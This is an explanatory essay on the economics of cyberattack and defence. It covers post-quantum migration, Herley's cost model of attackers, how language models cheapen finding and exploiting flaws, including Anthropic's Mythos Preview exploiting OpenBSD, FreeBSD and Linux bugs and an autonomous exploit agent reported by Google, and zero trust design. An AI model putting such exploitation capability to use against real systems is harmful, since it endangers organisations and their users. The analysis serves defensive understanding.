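Many people confused these findings with four papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November. One describes a quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of that family of algorithms.

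Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms the secret findings affect. The NSA asked operators to look for certain algorithms, including elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already called for P-384 and long RSA keys, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, says a reliable source, whom he doesn't name, told him P-256 was broken.

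The best public evidence for Valsorda's reading is a decision by Google. Browsers rely on certificate authorities to vouch for the identity of websites by signing certificates. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google said that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting authorities' keys that use P-256, and it urged website operators to move their own keys off that curve. The NSA's old preference for larger curves doesn't explain why Google would give the whole web three and a half months to drop this one. Still, neither the companies nor the governments have confirmed that P-256 is the problem.

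Schneier explains that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness against a real system. On an elliptic curve, the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself *k* times, and *k* is the private key. The number of steps the best known general method needs to find *k* is roughly the square root of the number of points on the curve. For a 256-bit curve, that is about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would again take about ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. If a hypothetical shortcut cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the same machine would need about 40,000 years. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the clinic's patients would be as safe as before. At 2⁸⁰ steps, the machine would need two weeks, and the public doesn't know how many steps the fastest possible attack would take.

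Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on a scheme would also solve some mathematical problem efficiently, but Hurst notes that how hard that problem is remains an open question. A general proof would have to settle P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), rumours that AI models were close to an answer peaked in the week before the announcement. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already choosing new ones. His exception was the case where AI undermines all the hard problems at once.

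Confidence in a cipher comes from a record of failed attacks. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that this confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and change in response to discoveries. She shared the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. A record of failed attacks is good evidence about attackers who have tried and published, but much weaker evidence about a new kind of attacker or one who keeps quiet. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that only people with access to secret information can say whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses.

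The same doubt applies to the replacements. The NSA's advice surprised Schneier at first, because cryptographers have studied the post-quantum algorithms for less time than the old ones, so the newer algorithms might be more vulnerable to AI. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its standards. Google recommends a hybrid, in which the two sides combine one secret agreed using ML-KEM with another agreed using an older curve, so an attacker has to break both. If Valsorda is right, though, the older half adds less protection than its designers intended.

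The urgency of the change depends on the threat model. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin observes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, and it worries about opponents who record traffic today and decrypt it decades later. Bellovin doesn't much mind if someone reads his shopping history in 75 years. The clinic falls between these cases. A twenty-year-old patient's diagnosis could still embarrass her at seventy, but somebody would have to think it worth recording now. Later upgrades can't protect traffic that an attacker has already copied, but they can protect against forged signatures, though only once the clinic's computers stop trusting the old keys. Until then, an attacker might use a forged signature to impersonate the booking website or send the clinic a false software update.

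Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. An executive order had already moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Agencies have missed such deadlines before. The government told them to adopt DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that an internet address record is genuine, by December 2009. Hurst notes that NIST's scans still find federal domains without it nearly seventeen years later.

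## How the cost of attack limits who attacks and how

Few of the clinic's defences are as strong as a 128-bit key, yet most organisations like it get through most years without a disaster. Herley, who studied online crime at Microsoft, explains this by what attackers can earn. He starts by noting that the internet had about two billion users when he wrote. Even if there were two million criminals, a third as many as the world's software developers, there would be a thousand users for each criminal. So most people can't be facing a determined attacker who tries everything.

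*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Herley and Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. A thief who learns the name can sometimes get into that person's bank account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts they opened were worth, so a thief who attacked people this way at scale would lose money.

### What an attack has to earn

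Herley writes the attacker's constraint as E{G} > C, meaning that the average gain from an attack must exceed its average cost. The average covers every attempt, including failures. The cost includes choosing victims, breaking in and turning access into money.

Suppose a gang spends $500 worth of its members' time on each small organisation it attacks, and earns $10,000 from each one that pays. It makes a profit only if more than one in 20 pays. The clinic may be easy to break into and still be safe from this gang if the gang can't tell it apart from hundreds of organisations that wouldn't pay.

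Herley argues that online crime has a meaningful cost, though many people treat it as practically zero. If any attack were free, criminals would run it against everyone all the time, and spam would crowd out all other traffic. There is also no reason to expect a script that finds dozens of victims today to find dozens more every day after that.

He divides attacks by how their cost, C(*N*), grows with the number of targets, *N*. In a **scalable attack**, doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost, so C(2*N*) is much less than 2·C(*N*). Mass emails that imitate a bank and worms that spread by themselves are both scalable. In a **non-scalable attack**, the cost is proportional to *N* because each target takes separate work. Examples are researching the clinic's director before writing her a convincing email, or sitting close enough to read the receptionist's screen.

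Everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, because they reach everyone. They are a minority of the known types, and they are hard to hide. An email sent to millions of people alerts both defenders and rival criminals, who copy it and compete for the same victims. Non-scalable attacks are easier to hide, but they are profitable only against unusually valuable targets. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley adds that the value must be visible from outside. The minister's file might be worth weeks of a blackmailer's time, but nothing on the booking website shows that the clinic has it.

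Criminals also have trouble getting paid. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with stolen passwords needs "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule can make only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, not passwords, limits this kind of theft. He cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million.

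This part of Herley's argument has held up worst. He mentioned ransomware only as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. It has since become one of the most popular ways to make money from a break-in, because nearly everyone wants their files back and criminals can get ready-made tools for collecting the ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes ransom gangs that delete the backups first. The gangs also split the work, with one group breaking in and handing the access to another, which runs the extortion. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

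### Finding a target worth the effort

A target is viable if an attack on it would succeed and pay more than it cost. If one organisation in 10,000 is viable, a list of a million contains 100 viable ones. An attacker who picked at random would succeed once in 10,000 attempts, but the gang needs to succeed once in 20. It therefore needs some sign, visible from outside, of which organisations are viable.

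If half of the viable organisations have an old version of a certain login page, the gang would attack those 50, along with every other organisation that has the page. For one attack in 20 to pay, at most 950 of the 999,900 organisations that aren't viable can have the page, which is a little under one in a thousand. The old page would therefore have to be about 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest. Herley gets the same figure from a general rule. If *d* is the share of targets that are viable and *T* is the share of attacks that must pay, a useful sign has to be about *T*/*d* times more common among viable targets, and here that is (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500.

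Few tests are that good. Herley gives figures for mammograms, which flag about 94% of the women who have breast cancer and 6.5% of those who don't, a ratio of 14.5. Doctors reached that ratio after decades of work and with millions of known cases, but a criminal has to find victims before he can learn how to recognize them.

A sign that works well for picking out viable targets when they are plentiful can be nearly useless when they are rare. Herley takes a sign that is right 90% of the time when one target in 100 is viable, and calculates how often it would be right if only one in 100,000 were. He gives 0.09%, but the correct figure is about 0.9%. Odds of 9 to 1 at the first density mean that the sign is 9 × 99 = 891 times more common among viable targets than among the rest, so the odds at the second density are 891 to 99,999. Herley divides 90% by 1,000 because the density fell by a factor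 of 1,000, but that shortcut works only when both probabilities are small. His conclusion still holds, since the gang would need about 113 attempts per success and would spend about $57,000 to earn $10,000.

Herley uses this to decide which attacks a defender can neglect. The best candidates are attacks that take effort for each target, have few viable targets, which are hard to recognise, and yield something hard to sell. He guesses that spying on a screen from nearby would be profitable for perhaps one screen in 100,000, so the clinic might reasonably leave the receptionist's monitor where it is and spend the money on backups.

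A bank could use the same arithmetic to defend itself. Creating thousands of fake accounts that hold no money would lower *d* and waste the time of anyone guessing passwords.

### The work-averse attacker

Herley's argument is mostly theoretical. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) tested a related idea on records of real attacks. Earlier work by Allodi and Massacci had found that attackers on the web were not exploiting every available flaw, but only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases.

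In their model, developing a new exploit has a large one-off cost, while continuing to use an old one costs almost nothing, and the old one loses value only as people patch. Suppose an exploit works on a million machines, and every six months owners patch 90% of those still vulnerable. After the first six months, 100,000 vulnerable machines remain. Herley cites a criminal market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines, so the remaining machines could still be worth $10,000 or more. A second exploit for the same version of the software would cost money to develop and would reach mostly the same machines, so a sensible attacker waits until the first one stops being profitable.

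Allodi and colleagues derived three main predictions. Mass attackers should use only one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits. The researchers checked these predictions against more than two million records from over a million computers running software from Symantec, an antivirus company. Each record paired two attacks on similar machines and gave the time between them.

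The first prediction held for most kinds of software. The second attack usually used the same vulnerability as the first, and attackers rarely used two different vulnerabilities in the same version. The results for servers were unclear. Internet Explorer was an apparent exception, due entirely to one pair of vulnerabilities in version 7. The exploit for one was a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second exploit took almost no effort to make, which is consistent with the model.

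When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, both used the same exploit in about 20% of cases, which supports the third prediction. The evidence for the second prediction is less direct. Under the model, an exploit that is cheap to develop can be profitable with fewer victims, and pairs whose second attack used an easy exploit did hit fewer machines.

Other explanations could produce similar data. Perhaps only a few people can write good exploits, and they are busy, or perhaps attackers struggle to find suppliers. The researchers' statistical model accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The data are also old, collected in July 2013, and cover only mass attackers, not groups that choose a particular victim and pick exploits to fit it.

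Allodi also studied the supply side. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018), he describes joining a Russian criminal market that he calls RuMarket. Its administrators threw out inactive members in 2013, after the police arrested a prominent trader, and Allodi spent more than six months building a reputation on related forums to get back in. Standalone exploits sold for about $3,000 on average. Renting a kit of several exploits for three weeks cost about $700, but half the exploits in those kits reached the market more than nine months after the flaws they used became public. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that criminals used it on a mass scale roughly halved. This correlation comes from one market, but it is what one would expect if attackers watch their costs.

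### Attacks that are both broad and tailored

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that large language models change these costs. In their account, a criminal has had to choose between breadth and depth. He can attack millions of people in the same crude way or study a few carefully, but he can't afford to study millions. They summarise the economics in a simple equation:

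value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

Obscure software is often badly protected, but it has stayed fairly safe because popular programs are a better investment for attackers. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. The clinic benefits because its booking software comes from a small vendor. If a language model can find easy flaws for a few dollars each, a program with a few thousand users becomes worth attacking.

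The other change is in what attackers can do after a break-in. Ransomware does the same thing to every victim because nobody has time to read a million people's files. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the reading, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A language model found more than 600 passwords with under 5% false alarms, while the best conventional tool found just over 300 and nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. The model also found that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use.

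The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and the language models cost $60 to $100, so in 2025 the extra passwords were worth the price only if each would sell for more than about 40 cents. But $60 to $100 is only 40 to 67 cents per employee, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. Mistakes don't matter much either, because if a tenth of the attempts fail when the model reports a nonexistent flaw, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the income.

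Cheaper attempts also weaken the protection that Herley found in the selection problem. If the gang's cost per organisation falls from $500 to $5, it breaks even with one success in 2,000 attempts. The sign it looks for then needs to be only five times more common among viable targets than among the rest, so it can be less discriminating than a mammogram. At $1 an attempt, the gang breaks even by attacking every organisation on the list, so looking like the others no longer protects the clinic. This assumes that the whole cost falls, including the cost of collecting the money, but the Enron test measured only the reading.

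### What Mythos Preview did to the price of an exploit

In 2025, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues thought language models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. That was out of date by April 2026, when Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described an Anthropic model that had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). They gave the model a program's source code and a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, then left it to work.

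One of its finds was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches of the data have arrived. OpenBSD checked whether the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but didn't check the start. An attacker could send a start number so far out of range that OpenBSD's arithmetic overflowed and it treated the number as both too low and too high. OpenBSD would then try to write to a memory location that didn't exist, and crash.

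The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The full search of a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The cost of the full search is the right one to use here, since Herley's average includes the failures.

Writing exploits also became much cheaper. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, though in a test version without some of the browser's outer defences. In another test, researchers gave Mythos Preview 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. A skilled researcher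 has typically needed days or weeks to turn a published flaw into an exploit. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

Anthropic sells the model, but others have tested it too. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also concluded from its combined index of cybersecurity tests that the model was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws.

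### Tedious barriers and hard ones

Some protections work mainly by making an attack take longer. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect defences that make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible" to become considerably weaker, because a language model running at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to keep their value.

The model's attack on FreeBSD, another operating system, shows the difference. A 17-year-old flaw in its file-sharing service let anyone on the internet take full control of a server. To reach the flaw, the attacker had to know an identification number and the time the server had started. Guessing them could have taken up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) tries, but the model found that a newer version of the same service gave nearly all of this information to anyone who asked. It then had to fit more than 1,000 bytes of instructions into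 a 200-byte space, so it sent them in six messages. These obstacles would have slowed a human attacker but could not have stopped a patient one.

On Linux, the model found several flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them because the kernel's layered defences stopped it. It did manage to take over the machine when it started with an ordinary user's account, by combining two to four flaws.

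Carlini, Cheng and colleagues give two examples of hard barriers. One keeps the kernel at a random place in memory, and the other stops a computer from running instructions in memory that a program can write to, much like the fix in lc's story about fingerd. The model still got past the first by using another flaw to read the kernel's location, and the FreeBSD exploit got past the second by rearranging code that was already there instead of adding new instructions. A hard barrier is therefore one that an attacker can't get past by effort alone and needs some further flaw to defeat. For the clinic, an unplugged backup disk is a hard barrier to a gang in another country. An odd web address for the administrator's page is only tedious to find, because a program can try addresses all night.

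### From disclosure to exploitation

Once a patch is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Defenders are then safe only if they install the patch before someone finishes an exploit. Mandiant's "time to exploit" is the number of days between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher reports an estimated −7 days for 2025, meaning that attackers struck, on average, a week before the patch came out.

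A few very early attacks can greatly lower such an average. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth flaw 97 days before it, the average is −7 days, even though defenders had three days to patch nine of the ten. Mandiant's figures also come from the targeted attacks it investigates, so they describe different attackers from those in the Symantec data. AI does not explain most of the fall. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

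More recent figures also show that defenders have very little time to patch. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found attackers exploiting serious flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026. AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, according to the credit-rating firm Moody's. The clinic's office manager, who puts off updates for three weeks, therefore patches sooner than most of these organisations.

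These averages include only the flaws that somebody exploited, and most flaws still go unused. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, while the US cybersecurity agency counted more than 67,000 newly published ones in the year to September. That is about 0.2%, the same share that Allodi and Massacci found years earlier. The match is partly luck, because the two counts define exploitation differently, and another study that Allodi cites put the share at 15%. Still, attackers do not seem to have started using every flaw they could, though they have become faster at exploiting the ones they choose. Google counted only 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025, and its analysts attribute the rise to attackers exploiting published flaws quickly, possibly with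 AI's help, rather than to a surge in zero-days.

In one case, an AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its announcement, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

### Whether defenders gain in the end

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They cite the fuzzer as a precedent, a tool that feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. When fuzzers came into wide use, people worried that attackers would benefit. Attackers did use them, but developers now routinely use them to find their own mistakes. Developers can also search their code before releasing it, and one repair protects every user who installs it. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud makes a similar forecast in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI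 Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), but warns of a critical window of risk before then.

Anderson's imaginary contest between Paddy, the attacker, and Brian, the defender, shows how both forecasts could be right. Suppose AI speeds both up by the same factor, and Brian fixes everything he finds.

| Speed-up for both | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian missed |
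|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | about 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

A moderate speed-up helps Paddy, because Brian still misses many of the bugs, but a very large one helps Brian, because he finds them all. The model leaves out bugs introduced by new code, and it again assumes that every bug is equally easy to find.

It also assumes that Brian's repairs are instant, and they are not. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software first. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May 2026, the work had reached this point:

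| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Of the 530, Anthropic sent 175 to maintainers unchecked because the maintainers preferred it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write patches. The count of 75 patches came early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get, so it understates how many they will eventually fix. But if Brian could patch only 75 of every 530 bugs he found, Paddy would have about 860 usable bugs at the thousandfold speed-up, instead of 0.05.

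Companies that can change their own code do better at fixing vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using a weaker Anthropic model on their own software patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Since May, the evidence has pointed more to the window of risk than to the happier ending. Greig reports that monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. More disclosures help only if people install the patches, and *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports that the telecoms company Verizon found organisations taking longer to do so. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google and Mandiant had found an attack system that exploited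 flaws that already had patches, with no human involved.

### When the worst case returns

Herley concedes that the defender has to block every attack if the gain from an attack is unlimited or the attack is free, because the profit condition then rules out no attacks. Allodi and colleagues find the same limit in their own model, where an attacker can use any flaw at any time, even one that adds little, if a new exploit costs nothing to develop.

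Herley thought that neither condition is ever met. For thieves he is still right, since an exploit still costs $2,000 and someone still has to collect the ransom. But ordinary targets can lose their protection from a particular attack well before it becomes free. The gang in the example could attack everyone once an attempt cost less than $1. The calculation also applies only to attackers who want money. Herley considered turning access into cash much harder than it looks, but an attacker with a different aim might never need to do it.

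## How systems are built to contain an attacker who gets in

As attacks get cheaper, more organisations will have intruders on their networks, and the damage will depend on how much they can reach. **Assume breach** means designing a system as if an attacker is already inside. The clinic still tries to keep the ransom gang out, but it also asks how many of its 40,000 records the gang could reach from the receptionist's computer.

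### From the firewall to zero trust

In the 1990s, most organisations protected their networks mostly with a firewall at the edge. Bill Cheswick, who built such a gateway for the phone company AT&T, described the result in 1990 as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". In *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, a history of how the field moved away from this design, Spencer and Pizio (2023) caution that its advocates were less naive than later critics claimed. Securing one gateway was much easier than configuring thousands of different machines. By 1994 the Internet Architecture Board had already reported a worry that firewalls made people careless about everything behind them.

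In 2003 a group of corporate security chiefs founded the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell. One founder, Paul Simmonds, recalled that in the 1990s the drug company AstraZeneca had 137,000 active addresses inside its network perimeter and about 2,500 firewall rules that nobody had documented. Partner companies and travelling staff also needed ways through. Simmonds called the perimeter a sieve that kept out "the lumps", such as amateurs using other people's tools. In its 2007 "commandments", the forum said that every device should be able to stay secure on an untrusted network, and that an asset is generally easier to protect when its defences are close to it.

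The founders took inspiration from cash boxes that stain the banknotes with ink when a thief forces them open. The thief gets the notes but can't spend them, so the vans that carry them need less armour. Encrypting the clinic's backup disk works the same way. In Herley's terms, encryption lowers the gain from an attack instead of raising the cost. It doesn't help against a gang that locks up the records for ransom, because the gang doesn't need to read them.

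Google redesigned its corporate network after Operation Aurora, a 2009 intrusion attributed to the Chinese government, in which the attackers stole intellectual property. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, said the company had been building strong outer defenses but giving wide access to anyone who got past them. Under the new design, BeyondCorp, Google was removing its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet, so being in the office would no longer give an employee special access (Ward and Beyer, 2014, *BeyondCorp*).

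John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the name **zero trust** for this approach. *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's guide to it (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), says that no user or device should get access merely because it is on the organisation's network or belongs to the organisation. The guide compares a traditional network to an airport where staff screen passengers once and then treat everyone in the boarding area as safe. Zero trust puts a checkpoint as close as possible to each protected resource, so that passing one gives access to very little else.

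Government agencies now recommend designing systems to contain an attacker who gets in. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) lists "assume breach" as a principle and sorts the Pentagon's 152 zero trust activities into five phases. The target level consists of 91 of those activities. In its 2021 design principles, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations not to trust any network, including their own.

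### One stolen password

Suppose the ransom gang sends the clinic's receptionist an email that seems to come from the booking software's vendor. She follows a link in it and types her password into a copy of the clinic's login page. At six that evening, the gang logs in with her password through the remote-access service that staff use from home.

If the clinic has a **flat network**, every machine can connect to every other. The receptionist's account can open the shared staff folder, where the IT contractor once saved the server's administrator password. The gang connects to the server, logs in as the administrator, copies the patient table, deletes the backups and encrypts everything else. The firewall worked correctly but didn't stop the gang, because they used a way in that the clinic keeps open for its staff.

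**Least privilege** means giving each account only the access its owner's job requires. The receptionist has to be able to look up any patient, since anyone might phone, but she doesn't need to export the whole table or read the contractor's notes. The gang can't do those things with her account either, though it can still look up patients one at a time. If the clinic extends its website's limit of fifty records an hour to staff accounts, copying all 40,000 would take 800 hours, or more than a month without a break. Least privilege doesn't help if a flaw in the server gives users powers the clinic never granted. It also tends to weaken over time, because people who change jobs often keep their old permissions.

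**Segmentation** divides the network into zones and blocks all traffic between them except what the clinic has chosen to allow. The reception computers can reach the records application but not the server's administrator login or the backups. Even if the gang finds the administrator's password, it can't log in from reception. But the permitted path stays open, so a flaw in the records application could still let the gang through. Traffic within each zone is also unrestricted, so one infected reception computer can infect another.

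Repeated authentication means checking a user's identity at each new request, instead of once in the morning. It usually includes **multi-factor authentication**, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Requiring a code would have stopped the gang at the remote login, since it had only the password. But a better fake page would have asked for the code as well and passed both to the real site within seconds. Malicious software on the receptionist's own computer could also wait until she had logged in. Rose and colleagues similarly note that an attacker with a personnel officer's login and work computer may still be able to open the employee database. More frequent checks give such an attacker less time, but they also interrupt the staff, and people who face too many security demands get less work done.

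**Logging** records who did what. It blocks nothing by itself, but it can show that the receptionist's account is opening fifty files an hour at three in the morning, and the clinic can use the logs afterwards to work out which patients to warn. Somebody has to read the logs, and the clinic has to keep them where the gang can't delete them. Rose and colleagues point out that much of the traffic on a network may be encrypted, so defenders can see which machines are communicating but not what they are sending. Logs are also worth stealing, because an attacker can use them to work out how the network is built.

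Even with all these measures, the gang might still get in, but if nobody looked at the logs until eight the next morning, it would have copied 700 records instead of 40,000, and the backups would be intact. The measures do much less to stop a receptionist from looking up her neighbour, since she is allowed to open the files.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the clinic relies on three layers (the second login factor, segmentation, and an alarm that cuts off unusual activity) and each stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of attacks get through, or 1 in 1,000.

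Suppose that a shared flaw defeats all three layers together in 2% of cases, perhaps because the contractor manages them from one account that an attacker sometimes gets hold of. The share that gets through is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 1 in 48. That is 21 times as many as before, though each layer is nearly as good as it was. Engineers call the failure of several layers from one shared cause a **common-cause failure**. The overloaded password manager at Google was an accidental example.

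| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if layers fail independently | Attacks that get through if a shared flaw defeats every layer in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 34 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 48 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |

Even with the shared flaw, three layers let through less than a fifth as many attacks as one, so layers are useful even though they can fail together. But the fourth layer adds almost nothing, and no number of further layers could bring the share of attacks that get through below 1 in 50. Halving the shared flaw to 1% would bring it down to about 1 in 91 with only three layers. Coral's objection to hiding seven keys on one disk is therefore a good argument against adding more layers of the same kind, but a weaker argument against having a second layer.

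The 2% is invented, and a real clinic could hardly measure its own figure, since the worst shared flaws are the ones nobody has noticed. The risk also depends on whether the figure describes attempts or clinics. A gang that makes 100 different attempts on one clinic has about a 10% chance of getting through three independent layers. If only 2% of clinics have the shared flaw, the average chance rises to just 11%. If every clinic has it and each attempt has a 2% chance of finding it, the chance is 88%.

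All of this assumes that attackers hit the shared flaw by chance, but attackers look for such flaws and tell each other about them. If a tenth of all attacks used the flaw, the three layers would let through about 1 attack in 10, as many as a single layer without the flaw. Lohn's more hopeful result about adding barriers holds only if the barriers are independent.

### The component that every layer depends on

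In a zero trust network, the software that controls access is an obvious place for attackers to look for a shared flaw. A policy engine decides whether to grant each request, and a related component then opens or refuses the connection. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can change the engine's rules could disrupt the whole organisation, by accident or on purpose, and that an attacker who takes over the related component could approve connections that the rules forbid. Spare copies of this software would have the same flaws, like the clinic's identical second server.

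The Jericho Forum anticipated this in 2007. Its tenth commandment requires independent control of keys and privileges, including administrators', because otherwise there will always be a weakest link at the top. At the clinic, the contractor might control the firewall while the office manager holds the only login to the backups, so the gang would have to trick two people. In an office of thirty, though, the manager may well give the contractor her login the first time a backup fails.

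The US Air Force may recently have had a failure of this kind. In November, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported a break-in at the service's main cloud system, which handles personnel and logistics data. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) reported that Cloud One has a zero trust design, and cited a single source who said the intruders had used a software flaw to reach its control plane, the part that manages the rest. The Pentagon has not confirmed the attack. Kindervag, who now works for the security vendor Illumio, told Bernstein that when a system labelled zero trust fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process", though he was not referring to this case. If that is true by definition, no breach could count as evidence against zero trust.

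The assume-breach model is stricter than the firewall model but much less strict than the worst-case standard. It no longer assumes that everyone inside is friendly, as Coral would want, but it still assumes that the attacker doesn't control the policy engine. Rose and colleagues also say that an agency could cut a resource off from the network and allow access only from a directly connected terminal, but that this would usually be too restrictive.

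### What researchers have measured

The best evidence is for multi-factor authentication. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft, which sells multi-factor authentication, studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They estimated that a second factor cut the risk of compromise by 99.2%, or by 98.6% where the password had already leaked. The accounts weren't randomly assigned a second factor, so some of the difference may come from more careful users.

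Google reported in 2019 that a code sent by text message blocked all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. The lower rate for targeted attacks is what one would expect if the password and the code are not fully independent layers, since a determined attacker can trick the same person into giving up both. Hardware security keys do better against phishing because their reply works only on the genuine website.

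These figures are for individual accounts, and the gang needs only one of the clinic's thirty. It may find an old account where nobody turned on the second factor.

Evidence for segmentation, and for zero trust as a whole, is much thinner. Rose and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field still needed ways to measure whether zero trust worked better than older strategies. Comparisons are difficult because an organisation that divides its network carefully probably patches carefully too. Rose and colleagues also expected attackers to respond by targeting second factors and any parts of a network that still relied on the old perimeter. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, assessed the zero trust plans of 22 federal agencies but not whether break-ins had become rarer or less damaging. Only five had fully addressed the guidance that GAO selected.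 GAO told at least four departments, including Energy and Education, that their plans needed to do more to identify who and what was using their systems, which an agency has to know before it can apply least privilege.

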